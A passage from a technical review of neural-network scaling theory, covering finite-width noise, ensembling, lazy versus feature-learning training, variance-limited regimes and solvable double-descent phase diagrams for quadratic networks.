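Beyond the peak, the random initial weights still reduce accuracy, but by less as the network widens. In the lazy regime, the initial NTK is an average over neurons, so it differs from its infinite-width value by about h^(−1/2). The time needed to fit the data approaches a constant at large width, and the kernel's fluctuations produce fluctuations of the same order in the trained predictor.

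The same power of h has a different origin in feature-learning networks. In the mean-field limit, the density of neurons at the start of training determines what the network learns. A finite network starts with h neurons sampled at random from that density, and the sample deviates from it by about h^(−1/2). This accounts for the output variance of 1/h that Geiger and colleagues measured in both regimes.

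To see what the fluctuations do to the error, write the output as f̄ + δf, where f̄ is the average over initialisations and δf averages to zero. For a target y and squared error, the excess error is

$$\left\langle(\bar f+\delta f-y)^2\right\rangle-(\bar f-y)^2=2(\bar f-y)\langle\delta f\rangle+\langle\delta f^2\rangle=\langle\delta f^2\rangle\sim\frac1h .$$

In classification, δf shifts the boundary between the classes by about δf divided by the slope of the output there. The effects of opposite shifts roughly cancel to first order, so the excess error again scales as δf², and therefore as 1/h. This also requires the average boundary to be near the best possible one, since otherwise random shifts could improve it.

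For digits reduced to 10 components, the 2019 experiments gave the fit

$$\text{test error}\approx0.054+6.4\,N^{-1/2}-49\,N^{-3/4}.$$

The leading correction scales as N^(−1/2), or 1/h. The formula gives an error of 6.6% at 100,000 parameters, 5.9% at a million and 5.4% in the limit of infinite width. At 100,000 parameters, the last term cancels about 43% of the one before it, which makes the decline look slower than 1/h over the range that experiments cover. When Geiger and colleagues left the exponent of N free in a fit to the gap between single networks and ensembles, they got 0.42 instead of 0.5.

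Averaging several networks gives the same reduction in error as widening one network, with fewer parameters. The excess error of an ensemble of n networks of width h is proportional to 1/(nh), the same as for one network of width nh, but the ensemble has about nh² parameters and the single network about n²h². Ten networks of width 100 should therefore have no more error from initialisation noise than one network of width 1,000, with a tenth of the parameters.

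Convolutional networks trained on a standard set of small colour photographs showed the benefit of ensembles. Width here is the number of channels per layer, and the threshold lay between 24 and 28 channels. Single networks with 40 to 64 channels classified 67% to 72% of the test images correctly, while ensembles of 20 of these networks reached more than 80%. The widest single networks, with up to 2,048 channels, reached about 77.5%. These widest networks have little noise left, so lower noise cannot explain why the ensembles did better. A likely cause is the drift towards lazy training at fixed α, described earlier.

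### Where the threshold meets the lazy boundary

The growth law for the output also gives an estimate of how steeply the lazy boundary bends upwards near the threshold. When the output has to reach size one, training moves each neuron's input by about 1/(α√h). An output A times as large needs about A times the movement, and near the threshold A is about B/(N − N*). The movement reaches order one, and lazy training ends, at

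$$\alpha\sqrt h\sim\frac{B}{N-N^*}.$$

If B is comparable to N*, the crossover lies near α√h = 10 for a network with 10% more parameters than the threshold, and near 100 for one with 1% more. This formula is a rough estimate, and the 2020 measurements are too imprecise near the threshold to test it.

More training examples raise N*, so a lazy network of fixed width and output scale comes closer to the threshold and eventually starts to learn features.

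### Newer measurements, including transformers

Recent experiments on images confirm the threshold but show that the peak is not universal. *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026) reports that fully connected networks fitted all 10,000 digits once they reached a width of 32, with 27,562 parameters. Test accuracy rose from 95.4% at that width to 96.9% in the largest networks. The threshold of 2.8 parameters per example is higher than the 0.35 for random data, but these networks take all 784 pixels as input, which puts about nine-tenths of their parameters in the first layer. The original experiments reduced the digits to 10 components to avoid this imbalance. In the 2026 paper, convolutional networks trained on colour photographs did show an error peak near the threshold.

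*Penalizing Localized Dirichlet Energies in Low Rank Tensor Products* (2026) varied the width of a simple network from 2 to 10,000 neurons at several training set sizes, again on digits. The fitting threshold appeared at every size, but only the part of the double-descent curve beyond it was visible. *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations* (2025) notes that wrong labels in the training set make the error peak much higher. A clean and easy dataset may therefore show little of the peak.

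Cheng and Spiegel (2026), in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, used this effect to test ensembles of convolutional networks. When they replaced 20% of the training labels at random, ordinary ensembles needed at least 32 members for test error to fall steadily with width. With entirely random labels, a smaller peak remained after averaging 16 networks. The 20 networks that were enough in 2020 are therefore not enough for every dataset.

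They also built ensembles by adding noise to each gradient step and pulling the weights towards a Gaussian distribution, and these showed no pronounced peak. With random labels, the best possible loss is 2.303, which a network gets by giving all ten classes equal probability. Near the threshold, the sampled ensemble had a loss of 2.303 and single networks averaged 8.659. The improvement cannot be attributed to averaging alone, because the pull on the weights acts much like weight decay.

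For transformers, researchers now measure the threshold in bits. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) trained small transformers of six widths on random datasets of eight sizes. The maximum information they stored grew linearly with the number of parameters, at about 0.78 bits per parameter, in line with the proportional threshold found in 2018. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) reports a higher 3.64 bits per parameter for GPT-style language models. In these models, double descent began when the information in the dataset exceeded this capacity, for both random strings and real text.

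A random binary label carries one bit, so the 2018 threshold for fully connected networks corresponds to about 2.8 bits per parameter. This figure is only loosely comparable with the transformer measurements, because the fully connected networks had to fit every example, whereas the transformer measurements include information from partly learned examples.

Studies of how large models improve with size generally show no peak. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) suggests that early stopping and stochastic gradient descent may have removed it from the curves for language models and vision transformers. The language models may also have been too small to reach the peak. At the measured capacity of 3.64 bits per parameter, a language model with a billion parameters can memorise about 455 megabytes. If a model is trained on far more text than it can memorise,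 it is too small to reach the fitting threshold, and making it somewhat larger would not bring it to the peak.

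## Training set size against output scale: when finite width starts to raise the error

Well beyond the fitting threshold, the random initial weights of a network of width h add an amount of order 1/h to its test error. More training data does little to reduce this amount, while the rest of the error keeps falling as the training set size P grows. Once the random part is larger than the rest, further data brings little improvement. In their 2022 experiments, Atanasov and colleagues measured the value of P at which this happens and how it depends on the output scale α.

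In their polynomial task, the inputs lie on a sphere in 10 dimensions but the target depends on only one direction, so a network that learns to ignore the other nine should need fewer examples. The networks used max(0, z) neurons, mostly in two hidden layers. For comparison, the experimenters calculated the error of the infinite-width kernel limit, which falls as P^(−2) on this task.

### Three maps of the same networks

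Atanasov and colleagues mapped three quantities against P and α: the test error of individual networks, the share of that error removed by averaging 20 networks, and the alignment of the final NTK with the target.

| Region | Test error | Share removed by ensembling | Alignment with the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small P, large α | High, close to the kernel limit | Small | Low |
| Small P, small α | High, slightly below that of lazy networks | Small | Lower than at large P |
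| Large P, large α | Levels off above the kernel limit | Largest on the map | Low |
| Large P, small α | Lowest on the map | Smaller than for lazy networks, but rising with P | Highest on the map |

Lazy networks have about the same error as the kernel limit when the training set size P is small. As P grows, their error becomes higher than the limit's, and it is never lower. Most of the gap comes from random initialisation, since averaging networks with different initialisations nearly closes it. Bagging, which averages networks trained on different training sets, helps much less.

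Feature-learning networks have lower error than the kernel limit only over a middle range of training set sizes P. Averaging makes less difference in this range, because their advantage comes from a kernel that suits the task. At larger P, their error also levels off, while the kernel limit's error keeps falling.

How far this middle range extends depends on the task and the architecture. With 25 or 50 input dimensions instead of 5, feature-learning networks beat the kernel limit more easily, since there are more irrelevant directions to ignore. Deeper networks also beat it over a longer range, but this overstates their advantage, because the kernel limit itself gets worse with depth on this task.

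At a width of 1,000, even the smallest output scale on the maps lies in the crossover between the lazy and feature-learning regimes, so the maps compare lazy networks with moderately feature-learning ones.

### The training set size at which half the error is noise

Atanasov and colleagues defined the start of the variance-limited regime as P½, the training set size at which half of a network's test error comes from random initialisation. At that size, an ensemble has half the error of a single network. They estimated P½ by interpolating between the training set sizes they tested.

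A simple estimate explains how P½ depends on width. Write the error of a single network as the error of the infinite-width limit plus the contribution of random initialisation:

$$E(P,h)\approx c_1P^{-\beta}+\frac{c_2}{h}.$$

The two terms are equal at

$$P_{1/2}\approx\left(\frac{c_1h}{c_2}\right)^{1/\beta}\sim h^{1/\beta}.$$

On the polynomial task β is 2, so P½ should grow as √h, and at fixed α the measured values roughly did. At this rate, making a network four times as wide only doubles the amount of data it can use before noise dominates its error.

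With both constants set to one, a network of width 1,000 has

$$P_{1/2}\approx1{,}000^{1/2}\approx32\quad(\beta=2),\qquad P_{1/2}\approx1{,}000^{2}=1{,}000{,}000\quad(\beta=0.5).$$

These figures show how strongly P½ depends on β, but they can't be used to predict where the transition will appear on a particular map. The constants matter more when β is small. Doubling c₁/c₂ raises P½ by about 40% at β = 2 but quadruples it at β = 0.5.

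The square root is therefore a property of the task. It comes from the kernel limit's error falling unusually fast, as P^(−2), because the target is an eigenfunction of the kernel. Averaging an eigenfunction over all inputs, weighted by the kernel's measure of similarity, gives the same function multiplied by a constant. Kernel regression learns each eigenfunction at its own rate, so a target made of just one has no slower components left to learn. Most real targets contain many components, some very slow to learn, and their β is smaller.

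### How the data set the exponents

The term "variance-limited" comes from *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021), which examines why test error so often follows a power law in dataset or network size and distinguishes four cases.

| What grows | What stays fixed | Regime | Behaviour of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training set size P | A small network | Variance-limited | Approaches its limit as 1/P |
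| Width h | A small training set | Variance-limited | Approaches its limit as 1/h |
| Training set size P | A practically infinite network | Resolution-limited | Falls as a power of P that depends on the data |
| Number of parameters | Practically infinite data | Resolution-limited | Falls as a power of the number of parameters that depends on the data |

The variance-limited exponents are the same for every dataset. As argued earlier, random initialisation adds a variance of order 1/h, which sets the exponent in width. Similar reasoning gives 1/P when the training set grows.

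In the resolution-limited regime, the network fills in the gaps between training examples. If the inputs lie on a d-dimensional surface, halving the distance between neighbouring examples takes 2^d times as many examples, so the distance shrinks as P^(−1/d). If the network's output is roughly a straight line between neighbours, its error there grows as the square of the distance. The squared error then scales as the fourth power of the distance, or P^(−4/d), which gives β = 4/d.

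Bahri and colleagues confirmed the value 4/d for networks trained to imitate other networks, where they could set d. On standard image datasets the relation was less clear. Merging classes in a photograph dataset into broader groups did not change the exponent β, but adding noise to the images changed it considerably. β therefore seems to depend more on the inputs than on the labels.

They also found variance-limited exponents close to one across many architectures, loss functions and datasets. To measure the exponent in width, they trained networks on about 100 examples, with widths far above that number, and subtracted the calculated loss at infinite width. These conditions favour a 1/h law. As Atanasov and colleagues pointed out, the law holds at any fixed training set size P, but it does not give the value of P at which finite width starts to raise a network's error.

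Together, the two results imply that P½ grows as h^(d/4) when β = 4/d. The sphere in the polynomial experiment is nine-dimensional, so a generic smooth target on it would have β of about 0.44. With the same inputs and networks at a width of 1,000, P½ would then be about 5.6 million examples instead of 32, ignoring constant factors.

Values this large reach the fitting threshold, beyond which the network can no longer fit every training example. A network with two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons has about a million weights and, at the threshold measured for random labels, can fit roughly three million examples. This limit grows as h², whereas P½ grows faster than h² when β is below 0.5. If the number of weights needed to fit a task is proportional to P, a sufficiently wide network with β below 0.5 would therefore approach the threshold before P reached P½. Near the threshold, the variance rises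 steeply and the estimate c₂/h no longer holds.

### Why feature learning delays the transition

At fixed width, P½ was larger for smaller α, which means that feature learning reduces the noise by a larger factor than it reduces the part of the error that ensembling cannot remove. If it lowered only c₁, noise would make up half of the error at a smaller training set size. On the polynomial task, cutting c₂ to a quarter while leaving c₁ unchanged would double P½.

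Atanasov and colleagues attributed the reduction to how the kernel grows. In their networks, a small α means that every layer's weights start small, so the initial NTK and its random fluctuations are also small. The kernel then turns towards the training labels before it grows, and it turns the same way in all networks trained on the same data. The final kernel therefore depends mostly on the data, whereas in a lazy network it is still the random initial kernel.

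The argument is exact only as the initial weights shrink to zero. If each layer's weights are multiplied by σ, a network with three weight matrices has α = σ³, and the remaining variance is of order σ. At α = 0.1, σ is still 0.46. The argument therefore gives the direction of the effect in these experiments but not its size.

Holding α fixed also complicates the measured growth of P½ with width, because a network becomes lazier as it widens. At small α, this cancels some of the benefit of width, so the √h law is clearest for networks that are already lazy.

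Residual networks trained to tell animals from vehicles in photographs behaved similarly. Lazier networks had higher errors at every P, and ensembles of feature-learning networks did best. Once P was large enough, lazier networks gained more from ensembling, and the laziest became variance-limited first. Unlike in the polynomial experiment, the variance of the feature-learning networks eventually began to fall as P grew. These networks had a width of 64, so α√h ran from about 0.008 to 8, which extended much further from the lazy regime than the range in the polynomial experiment.

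### A model with noisy features

Since regression with the final NTK reproduces the error of the trained network, Atanasov and colleagues could replace the network by a simpler problem. Any kernel can be written as a sum of products of features,

$$K(x,x')=\sum_k\psi_k(x)\,\psi_k(x'),$$

and kernel regression is then linear regression on those features. In their model, the target is a linear combination of fixed features ψ_M, but the network has access only to a distorted version of them:

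$$\psi=A\,\psi_M+\varepsilon.$$

The matrix A mixes or discards some of the true features, and ε is noise. Both represent the effects of random initial weights. The model is simple enough for statistical physics methods to give its average test error.

More noise made the transition come earlier and raised the level at which the error flattened out, just as reducing the network's width did. When the experimenters set the noise variance proportional to 1/h, P½ grew as √h. This result checks the reasoning but is not independent evidence for it, because they chose the 1/h scaling themselves.

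Imitating feature learning by strengthening the feature that corresponds to the target lowered the error both before and after the transition. But a constant boost lowered the error too much at small P, where real networks gain little from feature learning, and it failed to reproduce the different slopes of the learning curves at different α. A boost that grew as √P, a rate that earlier work had found for kernel alignment, matched the curves better. The model still needs the strength of the kernel's alignment with the target as an input, because it cannot derive this from α or the architecture.

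### Averaging outputs, kernels or features

According to the model, three methods should remove the noise: averaging the networks' outputs, averaging their final kernels before a single regression, or averaging their features before regression. Atanasov and colleagues compared them on the linear target with networks of width 100, and all three reduced the error. For lazy networks, averaging kernels or features worked much better than averaging outputs. For feature-learning networks, the three methods were nearly equal, and averaging the kernels of many such networks gave the lowest error overall.

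An expansion in powers of the width shows why the methods can differ. The output of one lazy network is

$$f(x)=f_\infty(x)+\frac{a(x)}{\sqrt h}+\frac{b(x)}{h}+\dots,$$

where f_∞ is the infinite-width predictor, and a and b depend on the initial weights. The term a averages to zero over initialisations, but b in general does not, because regression involves the inverse of the kernel matrix and the average of an inverse differs from the inverse of the average. Averaging the outputs removes a and leaves the mean of b. Averaging the kernels removes much of the noise before the inversion.

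The leftover term changes the ensemble error by

$$\frac{2}{h}\bigl\langle(f_\infty-y)\,\bar b\bigr\rangle+\frac{1}{h^2}\bigl\langle\bar b^{\,2}\bigr\rangle,$$

where b̄ is the average of b over initialisations and the brackets average over test points. Beyond P½ on the polynomial task, f_∞ is so close to the target y that this change is at most of order h^(−3/2), which is small compared with the variance of order 1/h. On a hard task, f_∞ − y stays large and the change can be of order 1/h, as large as the variance. Ensembles of finite networks may then fall well short of the infinite-width limit.

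### What ensembles of narrow networks cannot recover

This shortfall was large in practice. Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023), in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, trained image and language networks of many widths, mostly using each example only once. They used the mean-field scaling, so wider networks were no lazier than narrow ones.

Early in training, wide networks had nearly identical loss curves and made nearly the same predictions on individual test examples. Narrower networks later deviated from the shared curve, and the wider the network, the longer it followed the curve. The width needed to follow it throughout training depended on the task.

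| Task | Training | Width needed |
|---|---|---|
| Small colour pictures in 10 classes | One pass through 5 million images | About 128 |
| ImageNet, a large photograph collection | Four passes, with random alterations to the images | About 512 |
| Wikipedia text (Wikitext-103) | One pass | About 4,000 |

Vyas and colleagues split the gap between a narrow network and the infinite-width limit into two parts. The first is the variance, which ensembling removes. The second is the remaining gap between an ensemble of narrow networks and that limit, which they called the bias of narrower width. This bias was larger on the harder tasks. At small widths it was much larger than the variance, so one wide network did better than a large ensemble of narrow ones.

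The earlier estimate that ten networks of width 100 match one network of width 1,000 holds only for the noise from initialisation, because an ensemble of any size keeps the bias of its members.

To find the origin of the bias, the experimenters studied lazy networks learning a quadratic polynomial from a continual supply of new examples. If the averaged kernel has eigenvalues λ_k, and y_k is the component of the target along the k-th eigenfunction, the loss after training time t is

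$$\mathcal L(t)=\sum_k y_k^2\,e^{-2\lambda_kt}.$$

Narrow and wide networks had almost the same eigenvalues, but in narrow networks the eigenfunctions had shifted so that more of the target lay along those with small eigenvalues, which take longest to learn. The final kernels of residual networks trained on the small colour images showed the same pattern. In the polynomial experiments, strong feature learning could reduce the effect.

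The expansion in 1/h does not account for the whole bias. A theory of small corrections to the mean-field limit predicts that the loss approaches its infinite-width value as a power of h, with an exponent of one for every task. Late in training on ImageNet and Wikipedia text, the loss did follow a power of h, but the exponent depended on the task and differed clearly from one.

Later theory also supports a bias that averaging cannot remove. *Deep Linear Network Training Dynamics from Random Initialization* (2025) analyses networks without nonlinear functions and finds that limited width and limited data both change the average prediction over initial weights and training sets.

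The results were less regular when the experimenters reused a fixed dataset. With 200,000 correctly labelled images, both bias and variance on the test set approached zero at large width, but with 50,000 images, half of them mislabelled, some ensembles of narrow networks beat ensembles of wider ones.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent experiments have tested parts of this account on larger models, with mixed results for the exponents. In *Beyond Scaling Curves*, Nikolaou, Krippendorf and colleagues (2025) repeated the variance-limited measurements on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and small photographs. They found an exponent of about 0.5 for the fall in loss with both model size and data size, and could not reproduce the value of one. They suggested that different learning rates and initialisations might explain the discrepancy. They also used the Adam optimiser and recorded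 each network at its lowest test loss, while Bahri and colleagues used ordinary gradient descent with small steps.

The width scan may also have crossed the boundary between the feature-learning and lazy regimes. Nikolaou and colleagues used LeCun initialisation, which makes networks lazier as they widen, and found that kernel-like behaviour began at widths of about 500 to 1,000. An exponent fitted across that range reflects both the decline of the noise and the loss of feature learning.

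Some larger models show an exponent near one in the number of parameters rather than in width. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) reports exponents of about 1 for model size and 0.54 for data, and interprets its models as variance-limited in size and resolution-limited in data. By the 4/d rule, the data exponent implies inputs with at least about seven dimensions. The interpretation of the size exponent is less secure, because the number of parameters in a deep network of fixed depth grows as the square of the width h. A 1/h law would therefore appear as an exponent of 0.5. An exponent of one in parameters fits the theory only if the model behaves like linear regression on random features, as the paper proposes.

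Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, found a scaling exponent of 1.02 in the number of parameters for language models trained repeatedly on the same 200 million tokens (word fragments). Their fit gives a loss of about 3.60 for a 300-million-parameter model and 3.43 for an infinitely large one. An ensemble of many 300-million-parameter models would reach 3.34, and an ensemble of just three had a loss below 3.43.

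Vyas and colleagues saw the opposite, but the training differed. The 300-million-parameter models were trained for 16 passes over their data, and the language models of 2023 for only one. Kim and colleagues also estimated that enlarging both the ensemble and its members would lower the loss further. By that estimate, even infinitely large models would benefit from averaging, so the variation between them cannot come only from the 1/h noise of finite width. One explanation Kim and colleagues cite is that data often contain several sets of useful features, and a single model tends to learn just one.

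In a simpler setting, Elsharkawy, Hooberman and Kahn (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification From Scaling Laws in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much the test loss varies between initialisations, relative to its average. At large P, this ratio stopped changing with P in both finite and infinitely wide networks. A centred network in the kernel limit would show no such variation, since its kernel is not random. The variation at infinite width presumably comes from the random initial output, which the 2022 experiments subtracted. The result therefore does not contradict the rising share of noise on the 2022 maps.

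*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) reports the broadest test, which covers several families of public language models. The loss that ensembling removes fell as the number of parameters to a power between −0.08 and −0.20. That is much slower than 1/h, which would give a power of −0.5 at fixed depth and about −0.33 if depth grew in proportion to width. Some ensembles paired models with different training recipes, so the variation between members was not always due to random initialisation alone.

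As models grew, the part of the reducible loss that ensembling removes fell more slowly than the rest. In one family, the exponents were 0.162 and 0.240, so a model ten times as large would have 31% less of the first part and 42% less of the second. If ensembling removed 20% of the smaller model's reducible loss, it would remove about 23% of the larger model's. Larger models thus gain relatively more from ensembling, and an ensemble becomes more competitive with a single larger model of the same total size. The exact shares depend on an estimate of the lowest loss that any model could reach.

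Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also varied the amount of training data for small models that predict text one character at a time. Beyond about 25 bytes of text per parameter, adding data barely changed how much ensembling reduced the loss. This agrees with the assumption behind P½ that the noise stays roughly constant as data accumulate. None of these newer experiments varied output scale and training set size together, so the evidence that feature learning delays the transition still comes mainly from the 2022 experiments on polynomials and photographs.

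## Diagrams calculated from solvable models

The experimental maps give a colour at each grid point, and finding an exponent means fitting a power law to a few sizes. For a few simple networks, theorists can calculate the test error instead. Their diagrams have a formula for every region and an equation for every boundary, and they extend to sizes too large to train. The closest counterpart to the experimental maps of width against training set size is in *How Width and Data Shape Generalization Scaling Laws in Quadratic Neural Networks* (Girardin, Troiani and colleagues, 2026).

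### Width as a cap on rank

Their network has one hidden layer of h neurons, each of which squares its weighted sum:

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt h}\sum_{j=1}^{h}\frac{(w_j\cdot x)^2-\|w_j\|^2}{d}.$$

The input x has d components, the output weights stay fixed at one, and the subtracted term makes the average output zero. Writing the weights as an h × d matrix W and multiplying out the squares gives

$$f(x)=\mathrm{Tr}\left[S\,\frac{xx^\top-I}{\sqrt d}\right],\qquad S=\frac{W^\top W}{\sqrt{hd}}.$$

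The output depends on the weights only through the d × d matrix S, and it is linear in S. Training would be ordinary linear regression if S could be any matrix, but a matrix built from h neurons has no negative eigenvalues and at most h positive ones, so its rank is at most h. A network with five neurons, for example, can respond to at most five directions of the input. Weight decay, which penalises the squared weights, becomes a penalty on the sum of the eigenvalues of S.

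The labels come from a target matrix S* plus random noise of variance Δ. The i-th eigenvalue of S* is proportional to i^(−γ), so for γ = 1.25 the tenth direction is about 6% as strong as the first. (This γ is a property of the target and has nothing to do with the feature-learning strength, for which other papers use the same letter.)

Girardin and colleagues made every size a power of the input dimension d to get clean boundaries, with h = d^ρ and P a fixed power of d. The error is then also a power of d, and the diagram shows the exponent in each region. Each point represents a rule for how the sizes grow together, as in the infinite-width diagram of Luo and colleagues.

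### Signal, noise and the four regions

According to the calculation, the trained network's matrix behaves like a noisy copy of the target:

$$\hat S\approx\bigl(S_\star+\delta Z-cI\bigr)^{+}_{h},\qquad \delta\approx\frac d2\sqrt{\frac{\Delta}{P}}.$$

Z is a random symmetric matrix and c is a shift due to weight decay. The plus sign and the subscript mean that training discards the negative eigenvalues and keeps at most the h largest. The value given for δ holds away from the error peak.

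The eigenvalues of the noise δZ fill a continuous band, called the bulk, which ends at 2δ. An eigenvalue of the target stands out above the bulk as a separate spike only if it is larger than δ. Leaving out a constant in the target's normalisation, the number K of visible directions therefore satisfies

$$\sqrt d\,K^{-\gamma}=\delta,\qquad\text{hence}\qquad K\sim\left(\frac Pd\right)^{1/(2\gamma)}.$$

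If h is smaller than K, every eigenvalue of the network corresponds to a real direction of the target. In a wider network, the remaining eigenvalues come from the bulk, which is pure noise. Under weak weight decay, this produces four regions in the phase diagram. The table gives the error above the unavoidable label noise, up to constants, for training sets somewhat smaller than d².

| Width h | Excess test error | Source of the error |
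|---|---|---|
| Below (P/d)^(1/(2γ)) | h^(−(2γ−1)) | Weak directions of the target that the network has no room for |
| From there to P/d | hd/P | Label noise in the surplus eigenvalues |
| From there to P^(3/5) d^(−1/5) | P/(hd) | Label noise, spread over more and more eigenvalues |
| Wider | (P/d²)^(2/5) | Label noise, now independent of width |

The first formula is the sum of the squared eigenvalues that the network misses, since summing i^(−2γ) over i > h gives about h^(1−2γ)/(2γ − 1). In the second region, each surplus eigenvalue is close to 2δ and adds (2δ)²/d, or Δd/P, to the error. There are about h of them, so the total is Δhd/P.

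At h of order P/d, the number of weights hd is comparable to P, and the network can fit all its noisy labels. At larger h, many solutions fit perfectly, and weight decay selects the one with the smallest sum of eigenvalues. The noise eigenvalues shrink as 1/h while their number grows as h, so the sum of their squares falls as 1/h. This decline ends when the network is so wide that weight decay leaves additional neurons unused.

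### One slice through the diagram

One example has γ = 1.25 and P = d^1.5, with noisy labels and weak weight decay. If the input has d = 10,000 components, P is one million training examples.

| ρ | Width at d = 10,000 | Exponent of the error in d |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 1 to 6 | −1.5ρ |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 6 to 100 | ρ − 0.5 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 100 to 630 | 0.5 − ρ |
| Above 0.7 | Above 630 | −0.2 |

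The exponent falls to −0.3 at ρ = 0.2, rises to zero at ρ = 0.5 and falls again to −0.2. Ignoring constants, the error at d = 10,000 is about 0.06 at a width of 6 and 0.16 at widths above 630. The formulas for either side of the peak fail at the peak itself, where the error depends on the weight decay. If the rescaled weight decay is d^(−0.5), the error at the peak grows as d^(1/6), which is worse than always predicting zero.

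This is the same double descent that experimenters found in networks trained on digits, except that here the lowest error is on the narrow side of the peak. Label noise causes the peak. Without noise, and with weak enough weight decay, the exponent follows −1.5ρ up to ρ = 0.5 and then stays at −0.75, so there is no peak and widening the network never increases the error.

### Why a width of six is enough

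The best width is the one at which missed directions and fitted noise contribute equally. Setting h^(1−2γ) equal to hd/P gives h = (P/d)^(1/(2γ)), which is the number of directions that stand out from the noise. The error there is

$$\left(\frac dP\right)^{1-1/(2\gamma)}=\left(\frac dP\right)^{0.6}=d^{-0.3}.$$

This is also the rate of the Bayes-optimal predictor, which makes the best possible use of the data given full knowledge of how they were generated, so no training method can have a better exponent. The six-neuron network has 60,000 weights for a million examples, far too few to fit them, but it reaches this rate because the cap on rank excludes everything except the signal.

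Raising the rescaled weight decay to order √P/d also cuts off the bulk, and gives a full-width network the same exponent of −0.3. Another option is to train a full-width network and then prune it, keeping only its largest eigenvalues. Pruning works over a much wider range of widths than training a narrow network does, at least in the version analysed in the appendix, which also subtracts a cutoff from the eigenvalues it keeps. By that formula, any pruned width from d^0.2 to about d^0.66 has the optimal exponent on this slice. At d = 10,000, a network pruned to 100 neurons is near the optimum, while one trained with 100 neurons from the start is at the peak.

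The learning-curve exponent β depends on how width changes as data accumulate. If the experimenter picks the best width at each training set size, β is 0.6. At a fixed small width, the error levels off at about h^(−1.5). This plateau resembles the bias that Vyas and colleagues measured in narrow networks, and its exponent depends on the target, as theirs depended on the task. Averaging several networks would not lower the plateau, because they all miss the same weak directions. At full width, the error rises as P^0.4 when P is between d^1.4 and d².

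### What the calculation leaves out

The diagram has no lazy region because Girardin and colleagues analysed the weights with the lowest possible regularised loss, which do not depend on the initialisation or the output scale. Their result therefore covers width and training set size but cannot locate the boundary at α√h of about one. The analysis also assumes unstructured Gaussian inputs and a target that the network could represent exactly at full width.

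The formulas are unproven predictions from statistical physics. The method is well tested when P grows as d² and h as d, and Girardin and colleagues extended it to other powers without proof. They trained networks with 400 or 800 inputs to check it and found excellent agreement, even at a width of one. However, at d = 400 the first region of the slice covers only widths from one to about three neurons, so a check at that size tests the full formula better than the exponents.

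The results for the middle of the slice may be less reliable. The method assumes that the near-optimal solutions all resemble one another, and a standard stability condition for this assumption fails at widths between d^0.2 and d^0.7, although Girardin and colleagues doubt that the condition is meaningful outside the usual setting. Their derivation also places the peak at P = 2hd. The factor of 2 is probably wrong, because hd adjustable weights cannot in general fit more than hd noisy labels exactly, but this need not affect the exponents.

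They conjecture that the same diagram holds for a single attention head, the component of a transformer that compares words with one another. An attention head also depends on its weights through a matrix whose rank is limited by the width.

### Training set size against weight decay

*Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks* (Defilippis, Xu and colleagues, 2025) contains an earlier diagram, with training set size on one axis and weight decay λ on the other. It covers networks at least as wide as their input, where the cap on rank has no effect. The paper treats quadratic and diagonal networks together. A diagonal network multiplies each input by two trainable numbers, a and w, and adds up the results.

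A diagonal network can only compute linear functions, but weight decay gives it a bias towards sparse coefficients that ordinary linear regression lacks. For a given coefficient θ = aw, the penalty a² + w² is smallest when a and w both have size √|θ|, where it equals 2|θ|. Penalising the squared weights therefore penalises the absolute sizes of the coefficients, which sets small ones to exactly zero. This method is known in statistics as the LASSO. In the quadratic network, weight decay does the same to the eigenvalues of S.

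Both networks have nearly the same diagram when the horizontal axis is an effective sample size Q, which is P for the diagonal network and P/d for the quadratic network.

| Weight decay | Effective sample size Q | Excess error |
|---|---|---|
| Weak, λ ≪ √(Q/d) | Between 1 and d | Q^(−(1−1/(2γ))) plus a noise term that rises with Q |
| Weak | Near d | λ^(−2/3) |
| Weak | Above d | d/Q |
| Strong, λ ≫ √(Q/d) | Between λd^(1/2) and λd^(γ+1/2) | (λd^(1/2)/Q)^(2−1/γ) |
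| Strong | Above λd^(γ+1/2) | (λd/Q)² |
| Strong | Below λd^(1/2) | No improvement over predicting zero |

For a quadratic network with γ = 1.25 and weak weight decay, the error stays flat until P reaches about d. It then falls as P^(−0.6) until P is about d^1.4, rises to a peak near d², and then falls as 1/P. Quadratic and diagonal networks differ mainly in the noise term, which is (Q/d)^(2/5) for quadratic networks and 1/log(d/Q) for diagonal ones. Because the logarithm changes slowly, noise dominates the error of a diagonal network after very few examples.

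Weight decay of order √(Q/d), up to logarithms, removes the rise and the peak and gives the Bayes-optimal rate. Learning curves measured at one fixed weight decay may therefore come from networks in different regions of the phase diagram, some with exponents of opposite sign.

Defilippis and colleagues also calculated how the eigenvalues of the trained weights are distributed in each region. Under strong weight decay, they go from all zero, to a few isolated spikes, to a full power law like the target's. Under weak weight decay, a noise bulk accompanies the spikes and swamps them at the peak. A researcher can therefore tell from the weights whether a high error comes from features the network missed or from noise it learned. Histograms from trained networks with 400 or 800 inputs matched the predicted shapes. Like the later work on width, these results extend a statistical-physics method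 beyond the setting where theorists have proved it.

### Features that arrive one at a time

The best width in the quadratic model equals the number of directions that can be recovered from the data. Nearly the same rule holds for a different activation function. *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks* (Nguyen and Barbier, 2026) considers a target that is itself a network, called the teacher, whose width k grows in proportion to the input dimension d (extensive width). The teacher's i-th neuron has strength v_i proportional to i^(−b), so some features matter much more than others.

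They asked which of these features the best possible learner could recover from P noisy examples. Feature i is recoverable only if

$$\frac{P}{d}\cdot\frac{v_i^2}{\Delta+\varepsilon}>c_\sigma,$$

where ε is the learner's current error and c_σ depends on the activation function. The features that are not yet learned act as extra noise, which is why ε appears beside Δ. Below the threshold, the learner's estimate of the feature has no overlap with the true one. As P crosses the threshold, the overlap jumps to a positive value. The learning curve is a staircase with one step for each feature. If b = 1, the tenth feature needs roughly a hundred times as much data as the first.

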